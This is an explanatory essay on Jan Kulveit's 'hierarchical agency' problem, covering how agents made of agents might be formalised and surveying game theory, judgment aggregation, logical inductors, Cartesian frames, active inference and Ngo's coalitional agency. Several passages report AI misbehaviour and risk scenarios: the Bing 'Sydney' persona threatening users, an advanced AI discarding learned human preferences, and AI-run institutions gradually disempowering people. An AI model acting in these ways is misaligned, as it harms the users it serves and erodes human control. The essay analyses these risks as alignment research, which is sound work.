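# Agents Made of Agents: Kulveit's Hierarchical Agency Problem and the Attempts to Solve It

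## The problem Kulveit posed in 2024

Jan Kulveit leads a research group in Prague that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He uses the term "hierarchical agency" for a common pattern in which an agent's parts are also agents. A firm has departments and employees, and a state has ministries and citizens, all with aims of their own. Kulveit thinks mathematics does not yet have a good way to describe how such an agent relates to its parts.

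In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit illustrated the difficulty with cults. He described cult members as slightly more robotic than other people, carrying out a strategy that benefits the group. They seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, yet when asked, they more or less approve of what they are doing. An economist who wrote down their preferences as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, would find that these preferences closely match the group's and would see no conflict. The problem lies in the relationship between the group and its members, which a list of the members' current preferences doesn't capture.

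Stating this precisely requires a definition of "agent" that covers both a person and a cult. Kulveit takes his from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do. We can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), ask how the system is supposed to function (the design stance), or ascribe beliefs and desires to it and work out what a rational holder of them would do (the intentional stance). We can take any of these stances towards any system, but some give much shorter descriptions than others. A physical description of a cat chasing a mouse would be enormously longer than "The cat is chasing the mouse." Kulveit defines an agent as a system with a short and efficient intentional description. A superagent is an agent composed of other agents, its subagents, and hierarchical agency exists where it is useful to take the intentional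 stance towards both layers.

*Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) presents the problem as a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's language model, after several drafts of an ordinary introduction had stalled. Claude proposed test cases for when a group counts as an agent, and Kulveit accepted the resulting distinction. An ant colony probably counts, because it is easier to predict the colony as something that tries to survive, grow and protect its queen than to trace each ant. A firm, with its strategy and its beliefs about the market, probably counts too. A crowd in a shopping mall does not, because although everyone in it is an agent, nothing coordinates them, and one can predict the crowd better from individual behaviour and the physics of moving bodies.

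Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents who happen to be in the same place. His working test is whether it is useful to treat the group as an agent. A superagent need not be a strong agent, and his example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but not much. A commenter under the post suggested that agency comes in degrees, and that people have more of it than mobs, firms or countries. The commenter added that a full theory must also let agents form and dissolve, since firms and countries do so all the time.

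### What a theory would have to do

The post's central claim is that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical formalism for these systems, and Kulveit gives three requirements for one.

Objects at every level must be of the same type, so that agents combine into an agent, which can combine with others again. Kulveit calls such a theory scale-free, and it treats no level as the one that contains the real agents. If a formalism instead has agents vote and produces a "contract", the construction stops after one step, because a contract has no beliefs and cannot vote in a larger body. Richard Ngo, who works on a related theory, objected to the word "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers that do three different things would be hierarchical but not scale-free. Ngo prefers "coalitional", because coalitions tend to divide into smaller coalitions.

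Kulveit also wants the formalism to be expressive enough to describe real situations, including layers that hold different beliefs, conflicts between layers, and a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense. Its objects must also represent intentionality, which here means beliefs and goals. Describing a firm that wants its employees to be more loyal requires both, because the firm's goal concerns its employees' attitudes, and the employees have their own goals, which may conflict with the firm's. Kulveit told Filan that Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, cannot express this because their objects have no goals. Voting theory includes goals, but it works from the parts to the whole and offers no easy way to work in the other direction.

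Kulveit most wants to describe formally how a whole can be kind to its parts. His model is a single mind. Some people run an "internal dictatorship", in which one motive suppresses the others. He would rather have each of his own desires (to reduce the risks from AI, to drink good tea, to spend time with his partner) do better because it is part of him. Members of a well-functioning family can likewise do more because of the family. A formal version would need a measure of how much power to act each layer has, and Kulveit leaves open what that measure should be.

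Kulveit compares current knowledge of hierarchical agency with the study of conflict before John von Neumann and Thomas Schelling. Writing on military strategy, gambling theory, board games and even ethics contained some informal understanding of cooperation and conflict, and he suspects that most people at the time saw no use for mathematics there. Game theory then gave these subjects a common language. The comparison explains the ambition of a project Kulveit himself called "a bit of a moonshot", but it gives that ambition less support, because scattered informal knowledge does not guarantee that a simple theory lies underneath.

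The aim dated from 2022. Kulveit had founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute, and its founding post, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, called for a "vertical game theory". On this view, existing game theory is mostly horizontal, relating person to person or state to state. The group also planned to study people whose own desires conflict, and ecosystems of many AI services in which no single system can take over. The group is small. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, a page of the university's Center for Theoretical Study, lists Kulveit as coordinator and five others. The wider field is small too. Shallow Review's survey entry *Aligning what?* includes Kulveit's post among alternatives to aligning AI systems one at a time, and estimates that the whole area has 5 to 10 full-time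 researchers.

Kulveit first looks to active inference for the mathematics. This theory from neuroscience, which began with Karl Friston and others, holds that a brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and passes on only the errors. The brain can shrink an error by revising its model or by moving the body to make the world match the prediction. Someone who predicts a cup of tea in their hand, and finds the hand empty, can drop the prediction or reach for the cup. To reach for it, the brain infers which muscle positions are most likely, given that the hand will soon hold the cup, and the muscles follow. In this theory, a goal is a belief too rigid to revise. Evolution fixed the prediction of a normal body temperature, so being cold produces an error that the brain can't remove by revising its model. Over a lifetime, a person also learns beliefs that serve the fixed ones, such as "when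 I go outside I will have a jacket on", and these work as goals too.

Active inference is attractive for a theory of wholes and parts because it treats nearly everything as one type of thing, roughly a belief, and because predictions and control flow both up and down a hierarchy in the versions closest to neuroscience. Filan questioned whether action and perception are really the same, since we should revise a belief that doesn't match the world but change the world to satisfy a desire. Looking at a picture of a cup does not satisfy the wish to hold one. Kulveit answered that both cases involve the same kind of inference, from an assumed state to what is most likely given that state. He granted that preferences also require fixed beliefs. Without them, the system would mainly try to make its surroundings more predictable. He compared the mathematics to physics in the 1920s, unfinished and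 confusing, and did not claim that it describes hierarchical agents yet.

### Why AI safety might need it

Kulveit's argument begins inside a single AI model. Training pushes the model towards both helpfulness and harmlessness, and one can picture parts of it tracking each aim. The parts interact, the whole changes, and the model may prepare data for its own further training. Kulveit's example of unresolved conflict is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on during long conversations. Sydney threatened users and tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Kulveit does not dispute the common view that this was plain misalignment, but he told Filan that the journalist presumably wanted a juicy story and got one, and that Microsoft had asked the model to be engaging. If instructions contradict each other and there is no rule for settling the contradiction,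 almost any behaviour is aligned with some reading of them.

He expects greater intelligence to make this worse. Adults discard some childhood wishes as foolish, and a much more capable AI might do the same with human preferences it had once learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Kulveit objects that the proposal has no equations. Nobody has specified which changes to a set of preferences count as fair development and which as one part suppressing the rest.

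The problem also arises when the AI has no inner conflicts but the person it serves does. In a toy model from the 2022 announcement, a person *H* consists of parts *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which want different things, share one picture of the world, and combine their wants by some procedure Σ, such as a vote. An alignment method *f* takes the person and returns an AI, *A* = *f*(*H*). That AI could, for instance, serve the current output of Σ or serve the parts directly, and these could be very different AIs. Under some definitions, the AI would also have a reason to make the person more consistent. The group thought this pressure on people could be dangerous.

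Firms and states are superagents that already exist. They do much of their thinking with human brains, helped by spreadsheets and other software, and Kulveit sees no reason why they could not move more and more of it to AI and remain agents. People have bargaining power over an institution that relies on them to think. As it needs them less, it loses a practical reason to treat them well. He compares this to states rich in oil or diamonds, where the wealth depends less on the citizens and democracy, on average, does worse.

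Filan objected that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has huge mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit replied that a country which had decent institutions before it found its resources may follow a different path, and that he expects a correlation, which individual countries do little to refute. The reply is fair, but if the order of events matters, the analogy is less alarming for states whose institutions are good when AI starts to replace their workers. Present democracies might turn out like Norway. *The Intelligence Curse* also uses the analogy, predicting that powerful actors will stop investing in ordinary people, just as resource-rich states neglect their citizens. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental progress in AI can erode human influence over the economy, culture and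 the state. Recognizing that danger doesn't require a mathematics of wholes and parts, but Kulveit wants one for the remedy, to specify what it would mean for an institution to stay good to people who are no longer its most capable members.

### Objections to the premise

Kulveit said he expected an AI system of general ability to be composite in the way a human mind is. A commenter on the post replied that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single mind. The commenter wrote that the idea dates back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expected the first AI systems of general ability, like the mind, to have separate components, but not ones much like agents. The thread contains no reply from Kulveit.

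By Dennett's test, this is an empirical question about whether talk of subagents makes behaviour shorter to describe, and neither side offered a measurement. A commenter on the 2022 announcement had pointed out that one can call any group of layers in a neural network an agent without changing the training process. The commenter meant this as support for Kulveit's view, but it also shows that such divisions are easy to make, and that one is worth making only if it helps predict something. Much of the safety argument survives even if minds fail the test, because institutions do have agents as parts, and a person can have conflicting desires without each desire being an agent. Vanessa Kosoy, who offered a toy model in the comments, thought that a good answer to when many agents count as one might even remove the worry about divided humans, since one could then treat a person as a single agent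 anyway.

The commenter who doubted divided minds also asked whether the key question was still how to align the agents at the top. Kulveit replied that the top layer, in his sense, need not be the powerful one, and gave the Tea Appreciation Society as an example. This clarifies what he means by "top", but one can still ask the same question about the most powerful agent. His argument about conflicting desires is a better answer. Until somebody says how to combine those desires, it is unclear what "aligned" means even for one AI that dominates everything else.

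Yudkowsky had made a similar but harsher objection in 2022. He wrote that the boundary between developers and one AI is hugely more difficult and more lethal than any other, and that the skills it demands have almost nothing to do with politics or institutions. He called the group's approach "a simply bad paradigm". Kulveit replied that they disagreed about continuity. As Kulveit reads him, Yudkowsky imagines a sudden jump to a single decisive system, whereas Kulveit expects gradual change in which the strongest AI remains much weaker than the rest of the world combined. Another participant, who had reacted to the announcement much as Yudkowsky did, denied that continuity was the main point of disagreement. Kulveit listed other questions that might explain the dispute, but it remained unresolved.

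One commenter raised a different doubt, that the culture of AI alignment leans too heavily towards formal methods. The commenter argued that in economics, politics and psychology, mathematics covers parts of a system, and people understand the whole by combining many partial tools. Kulveit answered that alignment needs specifications that hold up as the system reading them becomes more intelligent. One can train a model to minimise the KL divergence between two probability distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, or one can tell it in English to become less surprised by what it reads. Under heavy training, the English instruction would come to mean whatever the model takes "surprise" to mean, which may be far from what people mean by it. He thinks training on natural-language instructions works today mostly because it is shallow compared with the training that precedes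 it. This is a good argument for precise definitions, but it does not show that a single formalism has to cover firms, cults and minds, because several precise theories of narrower scope might be enough.

A reader drawing on physics gave the warning most relevant to the scale-free requirement. The reader wrote that symmetries can break completely between the micro and macro scales, and that in cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple local rules, the large patterns that emerge are hard to predict from the parts. A framework in which agents and subagents interact by the same rules could therefore miss what changes from one level to the next. Nobody in the thread replied to this warning. Kulveit's requirement is somewhat weaker than the framework the reader had in mind. Kulveit requires only the same type of object at every level, so a firm and an employee could still behave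 quite differently, though a theory that allowed too much difference would explain little by putting them under one type.

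## What game theory, voting theory and markets leave out

Kulveit claims that existing mathematics relates agents to their peers but not wholes to their parts. Taken literally, this is too strong. Several theories combine agents into something of the same type, and economists have models in which a firm wants loyal employees. But Kulveit seems to be right that none of the usual candidates meets all of his requirements.

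### Players, coalitions and the cult

A standard non-cooperative game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoffs represent fixed preferences. Players can also have beliefs, so game theory meets the requirement of intentionality. A modeller can make a firm one of the players, but if its employees are players too, the model has no way to represent that the firm consists of them. Because a firm acts only through its employees, the same act would appear twice, once as the firm's move and once as theirs.

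Cooperative game theory does have groups. It starts from a set of players and a function that assigns each subset the amount its members can secure together. Suppose three carpenters earn 1 each alone, any two earn 4 together, and all three earn 9. The main question is how to divide the 9. If each gets 3, every pair receives 6, more than the 4 it could earn by leaving, so the partnership is stable. But the partnership is only a set of three people with a number attached. The theory gives it no beliefs about the timber market and no preferences about what its members do, so it is a different type of object from a carpenter. In the conversation with Jan Kulveit, Claude made the same complaint about players, coalitions and games.

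Assuming fixed preferences is a bigger problem in the case of the cult. A recruit who can spend each evening with family or serving the group might at first value family at 10 and service at 2. A year later, the recruit values family at 1 and service at 10, and serves every evening. Judged by the preferences held at the time, the recruit is at 10 both before and after, and the cult has gained the recruit's service, so nobody has lost. But the switch from family to service is a drop from 10 to 2 by the old preferences and a rise from 1 to 10 by the new ones.

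Judging by the old preferences doesn't solve this. If the member later leaves and the original values return, leaving was a loss by the preferences the member had at the time. Kulveit wants preferences to be able to develop, so he can't simply keep the first set fixed. But he can't judge from the four numbers whether this development was fair, because they include no information about how it happened.

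Some models do allow preferences to change. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz asked how people should plan if they foresee that their preferences will change, and one answer is to treat the later self as another player. A recruit who foresaw the change would then decline the cult's first invitation, but few recruits foresee it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed weighing the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. If the old preferences get weight *w* and the new ones 1 − *w*, family scores 10*w* + (1 − *w*) and service scores 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*). Family wins when *w* is above 9/17, or about 0.53. The result therefore depends on a weight that somebody has to choose, and the calculation doesn't distinguish a member whose preferences were changed by the cult from one who simply grew tired of the family.

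Principal-agent models come closer to describing influence that runs downward, from a group to its members. In these models, one party (the principal) designs a contract to influence another (the agent). Suppose a task earns a firm 10, and an employee will put in the effort for any bonus above 3. If training made the employee care enough about the firm to accept a bonus just above 1, the firm would save 2 on every task. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton have studied firms that invest in getting employees to identify with them. So economists can model one of Kulveit's favourite examples, the firm that wants its employees to be more loyal. However, the principal is usually an owner or manager, who is a separate party from the employees and not a group made up of them. Kulveit deliberately leaves leaders out of his cult example because he wants to describe what the group does to the people who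 make it up.

The theory of team reasoning does give the group a goal. Suppose two people each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. High seems the obvious choice, but standard game theory also supports both choosing Low, since each player should choose Low if the other will. Michael Bacharach proposed that people sometimes ask "What should we do?" and then carry out their part of the best joint plan. Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden developed this idea after his death. In this theory, a team has a utility function, as a person does, and its members can act on it.

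Bacharach also considered teams in which each member reasons this way only with some probability. A team that does better when this probability rises would have a reason to raise it, much as a cult wants more devoted members. But his model takes the probability as a given fact of psychology, so the team can't change it. It also doesn't distinguish a member who came to think as "we" through friendship from one who did so under pressure.

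### What a vote produces

Kulveit complained that voting takes in agents and produces a "contract". This is true of an election that selects a policy, but not of aggregation in general. Kenneth Arrow's framework combines individual rankings into a group ranking, although Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies a few mild conditions.

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is a better counterexample because it is a positive result. It shows that if all members maximise expected utility, the group does so too, and the group follows its members whenever they are unanimous, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. That function can then be a term in a larger group's sum. If a department's utility is *a* + 2*b*, and a firm gives that department three times the weight of an employee *c*, the firm's utility is 3*a* + 6*b* + *c*. The theorem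 therefore passes the same-type test for goals, but it does less well on beliefs, because Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, whereas Kulveit wants layers that can disagree.

Ngo thinks the theorem allows too few kinds of group. Suppose Alice and Bob merge into one agent that has ten cakes to distribute, and each values cakes linearly, so that the tenth is worth as much as the first. The merged agent gives all ten to whoever's utility has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and the slightest incentive could lead the agent to give all the cakes to one of them. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have a reason to back out. They also can't make the merged agent value fairness, because its utility can contain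 only their two original utilities. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo had already drawn on Garrabrant's argument that the result of a bargain need not obey the axioms of expected utility.

A commenter replied that this misjudges what linear utilities mean. Someone who truly values cakes linearly will gladly accept a gamble with a slightly higher average. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply, and the budget buys 12 cakes for the cheaper one or 8 for the other. Splitting the budget gives each of them 5 cakes on average, while spending it all on the cheaper one gives each 6. If the all-or-nothing result looks wrong, it is probably because real people get less from each additional cake. With square-root utilities and equal weights, the merged agent maximises √*x* + √(10 − *x*), which gives each of them five cakes. Doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob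 two, so bargaining over the weights can produce any split.

Another commenter argued from Pareto optimality. Two AIs that merge should want an outcome that neither can improve on without making the other worse off, since otherwise they could both gain from a better merger. Once coin tosses are allowed, every such outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. In the linear case many outcomes tie, and the AIs can toss a coin before merging to choose which weighted sum to adopt.

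Ngo accepted the first commenter's points but answered that they depend on idealised bargaining. Each side can gain by lying about what its cakes cost, and either has a reason to renege once it learns that no more cakes are coming. A friend of Alice could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice gets to eat them. I think the commenters win the argument about cakes, but Ngo's answer still matters because Alice and Bob lie and renege after they have become parts of a whole. Harsanyi's sum represents them only as two utility functions and two weights, so it can't describe a whole whose parts are still agents. Ngo's own proposal starts from parts that keep bargaining.

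### A court with a mind of its own

Individuals' beliefs can also be combined into group beliefs, with a surprising result. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives the example of three judges deciding whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the appellant's confession was forced.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
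|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but most reject each of the two grounds for a retrial and most still vote to order one. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no rule can do all four of the following: accept every consistent set of individual judgments, always return a complete and consistent set, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same method from the votes on that question alone.

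To be consistent, the court has to give something up. It could demand a supermajority, which for three connected questions must exceed two thirds, but every vote here splits exactly two to one, so the court would decide nothing. It could also give one judge more weight, but that wastes what the others know. List and Pettit prefer to give up settling each question separately. If the judges vote only on the two grounds and let the verdict follow, there is no retrial, although two of the three judges favour one. If they vote only on the verdict, there is a retrial. Two courts with identical judges can thus reach opposite decisions. List and Pettit conclude that to be consistent, a group needs attitudes of its own, which we can't simply read off from its members' attitudes. This idea is central to their book *Group Agency*, which Sugden reviewed in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012).

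The argument assumes that the judges vote sincerely. Judge A wants a retrial and can get one by voting that the confession was forced, without believing it. The court then believes by two votes to one that the confession was forced, although Judge B is the only judge who does. Critics of group agency take such manoeuvres as a reason to study only the individuals, but Kulveit takes them as a reason to study both the individuals and the group, because Judge A has a goal about what the court believes.

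This still leaves out how the group affects its members. A group could put "our members should be more loyal" on its agenda and adopt it as a desire. But the aggregation rule treats that sentence like any other *p* or *q*, and nothing connects it to the members' actual attitudes, so the group would have no means of acting on its goal.

### Markets of simple traders

Kulveit thinks markets handle both directions better than any other existing formalism. Traders move prices, and prices change what the traders do and how rich they are. Two theories of reasoning with limited computing time model a single mind as a market.

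*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics. Its belief in a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. One of this condition's many consequences is that prices must settle down, because if a price swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer program can satisfy the condition.

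In a market, the whole and its parts are different types of thing. The market is a sequence of prices, which we read as beliefs, but it has no goals. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) expresses a trader as a function that takes the day and the current prices and returns quantities to buy or sell.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) repair much of this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces one decision after another, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. Its parts are "hypotheses", which also recommend an option and promise a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues state that the agent and its hypotheses have the same type. The hypotheses compete in an auction at every decision, and none can bid more than it owns. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that starts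 with 1, promises 0.6 and delivers 0.4 loses 0.2 each time, so after three wins it has 0.4 left and can no longer bid 0.6.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which Filan compared to welfare. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowance still adds up to an infinite amount over time, so a hypothesis that has been unlucky a million times will eventually be able to bid again.

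One could therefore use such an agent as a hypothesis inside a larger one. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, outside trivial cases, an agent that takes account of every hypothesis computable within some time limit cannot itself run within that limit. If we stack these agents, each level needs more computing power than the one below. That may be acceptable in a theory of minds, but a scale-free theory must also cover firms, and a firm doesn't always compute faster than its employees.

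Kulveit mainly objects that bids are too limited a form of interaction. The outcome changes if participants can make deals outside the market. Suppose two hypotheses can each earn 0.8. Competition should push their bids towards 0.8, which gives the agent an accurate estimate. If they agree that one will bid 0.1 and share the surplus, the agent badly underestimates its prospects. Filan added that people in a firm also talk to and advise one another, and may form smaller groups within it. Kulveit also wants to describe people who sabotage themselves, and he worries that parts with less computing power will lose out to the others.

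The allowance partly answers that last worry, since it guarantees weak parts another chance, though not lasting influence. A deeper limit, which more elaborate bidding would not remove, is that all hypotheses compete for the same reward, the agent's own. One hypothesis cannot want good tea while another wants to reduce the risks from AI, so they can disagree only about how to earn the most reward. The agent also disciplines its parts but cannot have goals about them, such as making a hypothesis more loyal or treating it kindly.

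### Frames without goals

Cartesian frames have almost the opposite strengths. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of acts for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a rule for which world results from each pair. For example, in a two-person sailing crew, one person steers left or right and the other raises or lowers the sail. The crew as a whole has four acts, and its environment is the weather. To get the frame of the person steering, we keep the two steering acts and move the sail into the environment. The result is another frame, so we can repeat the step. An assistant can therefore be a subagent of a sales department that is itself a subagent of a corporation.

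In voting theory, a group and its members have preferences over the same options. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with their own framework, in which a group can do things that no member can do alone. But the framework is about acts, and they leave a theory of utility to future work, suggesting that it would be fairly straightforward to add. Adding numbers is easy, and they do it themselves for a driver choosing between roads. Goals that differ between levels and concern each other are harder to add. If the entries in the table are the corporation's utilities, the assistant's frame inherits them, and the assistant has no separate goals. Kulveit had hoped that someone would develop the frames far enough to express what a corporation wants from its employees, but in 2024 he knew of nobody who had.

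The frames capture one harm of the cult that utilities miss. Garrabrant and colleagues also count an agent with fewer options in the same environment as a subagent, and they represent someone who has made a commitment this way. A recruit who has vowed never to see their family again has lost an option, and the frame includes one fewer option even if the recruit approves of the loss. But if the recruit could still go home any evening and has only stopped wanting to, the frame is the same as it was before the cult.

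## Building a whole from parts that have beliefs and goals

Other attempts start with parts that already have beliefs and goals and try to build a whole from them. Kulveit and his collaborators made one such attempt using active inference.

### Free-energy equilibria

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Kulveit co-wrote, puts agents based on active inference into a game. Each agent has two probability distributions over possible futures. One describes what the agent expects to happen under its policy, and the other is biased towards the futures it prefers. The agent looks for a policy that brings the two distributions closer together.

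Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, sets out such an objective in full. If the preferences come from a utility function *U*ᵢ, and we leave out a constant, agent *i* minimises

KL(*Q*ᵢ ‖ *Q*ᵢ⁰) − βᵢ E[*U*ᵢ]

Here *Q*ᵢ is the distribution over futures that the agent expects under its new policy, *Q*ᵢ⁰ is the one it expected under its old policy, and E[*U*ᵢ] is its expected utility. The first term is a penalty for departing from the old policy. The number βᵢ sets the weight of utility relative to that penalty, so an agent with a low βᵢ mostly does what it did before.

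In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its own objective by changing only its own policy. A Nash equilibrium has the same form, except that each player maximises expected utility. As every βᵢ grows without limit, habit stops affecting what agents do, and Hyland proves that free-energy equilibria approach Nash equilibria. If each agent acts only once, the probability that it chooses an act is proportional to that act's habitual probability times exp(βᵢ × expected payoff).

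In the earlier game of High and Low, both players do best if both choose High. If neither has a habit and β is 1, each chooses High about 80% of the time. If both are in the habit of choosing Low nine times out of ten, each chooses High less than 5% of the time. So the theory can describe two people stuck in a bad routine that both would like to leave. With β at 5 and no habits, there is also an equilibrium in which both nearly always choose Low, as in standard game theory. Hyland shows that games with a single move always have an equilibrium of this kind, but it is an open question whether longer games with hidden information always do.

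These agents have beliefs and goals, and their goals can concern what other agents see and do. For example, a manager could prefer futures in which the employees work late. The manager and employees are players, but the firm is not. The equilibrium is a list of policies, one for each agent, and the list has no beliefs or preferences. The theory therefore fails the same-type requirement, though its description of bounded agents is useful preparation for a theory of wholes.

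Hyland and colleagues also proposed studying cooperation by comparing these equilibria with joint minimisation of free energy. Joint minimisation is closer to treating the group as one agent, but Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, found that agents who each minimise their own free energy do not necessarily minimise expected free energy at the level of the group. According to *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), a group may also settle into an equilibrium in which a handful of agents control the others in ways that harm them.

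Later work has not filled this gap. Hyland's thesis calls how a group comes to have coherent beliefs, desires and intentions "largely unsolved" and leaves it to future research. In July 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, listed no later paper by Kulveit on hierarchical agency, though it did list a second 2024 workshop paper, which develops the objective for a single agent. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) includes groups by assigning each coalition an energy, which can be used to calculate the coalition's probability. It still treats a coalition as a set of agents with a number attached, much as cooperative game theory does.

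In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) addresses a different limitation. Standard active inference gives an agent a fixed boundary, with fixed sets of possible observations and actions, so it has no standard way to model how these change when someone gets on a bicycle. Smithe uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures compose, to let the boundary change. One system can then choose how to connect a second system to the outside world, and the two together form a third system, which can be part of a larger one. Smithe uses this to describe agents that manage other agents and pass formal goals down to them.

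This is promising for the same-type requirement, and it includes downward influence. But the manager is again one of the parts, like the principal in economists' models. Being able to connect two agents also doesn't show that the pair has a goal of its own. Smithe presented the work as an announcement of a fuller paper.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo's 2025 proposal starts from an objection to active inference. In that theory, agents can compete with one another but the goals inside each agent only cooperate, so the theory treats one level differently from all the others. Ngo thinks this is wrong about minds, because the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same person, and a goal that can learn from experience will find ways to win such conflicts or avoid them.

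The standard way to merge conflicting predictions inside an agent is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident part. A part can therefore gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. If one part predicts 10, another predicts 20 and both are equally confident, the agent predicts 15. If the second part claims to be three times as confident as the first, the agent predicts 17.5. Ngo wants rules under which each part does best by acting honestly, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece.

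For beliefs, Ngo suggests a prediction market like the one in Garrabrant's theory, where parts can specialise in what they know and profit from correcting inconsistent prices. For actions, Ngo suggests auctions like those of Oesterheld and colleagues instead, because the winner gets to carry out its whole plan. A trader who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by betting on any one piece of it, but a part that wants the plan to happen has to control every piece.

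Values are harder to combine than beliefs because no later observation shows who was right, so Ngo suggests a vote by random ballot. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose two parts of a person have half the votes each, and one wants to work all evening while the other wants to drink tea with friends. Each part values its own option at 1 and the other's at 0, so each expects 0.5. If both value an hour of work followed by tea at 0.7, they both do better by voting for that. Many such deals among many parts could build coalitions out of smaller coalitions. But the rule gives each part a reason to start from an extreme position, so that the others will offer more to move it.

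Ngo conjectures that ordinary utility maximisers, bargaining over how to make decisions together, would in many cases arrive at something like this combination. The market's prices would then be the group's beliefs, and the outcome of its votes would be its goals. Work by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, on agents that merge although they disagree about the future gives the conjecture some support. Such agents should in effect bet their influence on the disagreement, so that the one who predicts better gains power.

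One commenter thought the construction unnecessary, because a single agent could decide to listen to other agents and do what their coalition would endorse. This doesn't solve the problem, since we would still need to know what the coalition would endorse. Another comment suggested representing values as a second probability distribution, so that the same kind of market could handle both beliefs and values, although it would be less clear how to settle bets on values.

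If the conjecture is true, the proposal meets most of Kulveit's requirements. The whole and its parts would both have beliefs and goals, and the parts could want different things, unlike the hypotheses of Oesterheld and colleagues. But Ngo described the work as "vague and tentative" and asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills. It is also unclear how the three mechanisms fit together. For example, a part that keeps losing the vote could grow rich in the auctions by serving values it does not share, and the proposal does not settle whether that part could use its wealth to influence the next vote.

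### Pooling probabilities

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) works out the mathematics of a simpler model, without markets or bargaining. In this model, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution is both a prediction and a goal. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. This also suits language models, since pretraining maximises the log-probability of text.

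The whole is the logarithmic pool of its parts. If the parts have weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1, the whole gives outcome *o* the probability

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*w*ₙ / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as taking a weighted average of the parts' utilities, in the spirit of Harsanyi, and turning the result back into probabilities. A part that gives an outcome no chance at all can veto it. The alternative is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves. It amounts to picking one part at random and letting it decide, much like Ngo's random ballot.

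To see whether a part benefits, Lee and colleagues compare its average utility when the whole decides with its average utility when it decides alone. The difference is its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) − Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

Suppose two friends with equal weights plan their evenings together. Both strongly favour staying at home, but their second choices differ.

| | Home | Cinema | Concert | Each friend's gap |
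|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Second friend | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | +0.016 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.042 |

Under the logarithmic pool, the cinema loses 3.9 percentage points. Of these, 1.8 go to home, the first friend's favourite option, and 2.1 go to the concert, their least favourite. The first friend likes home so much more than the cinema that they still prefer the result. Under the linear pool, all the points the cinema loses go to the concert.

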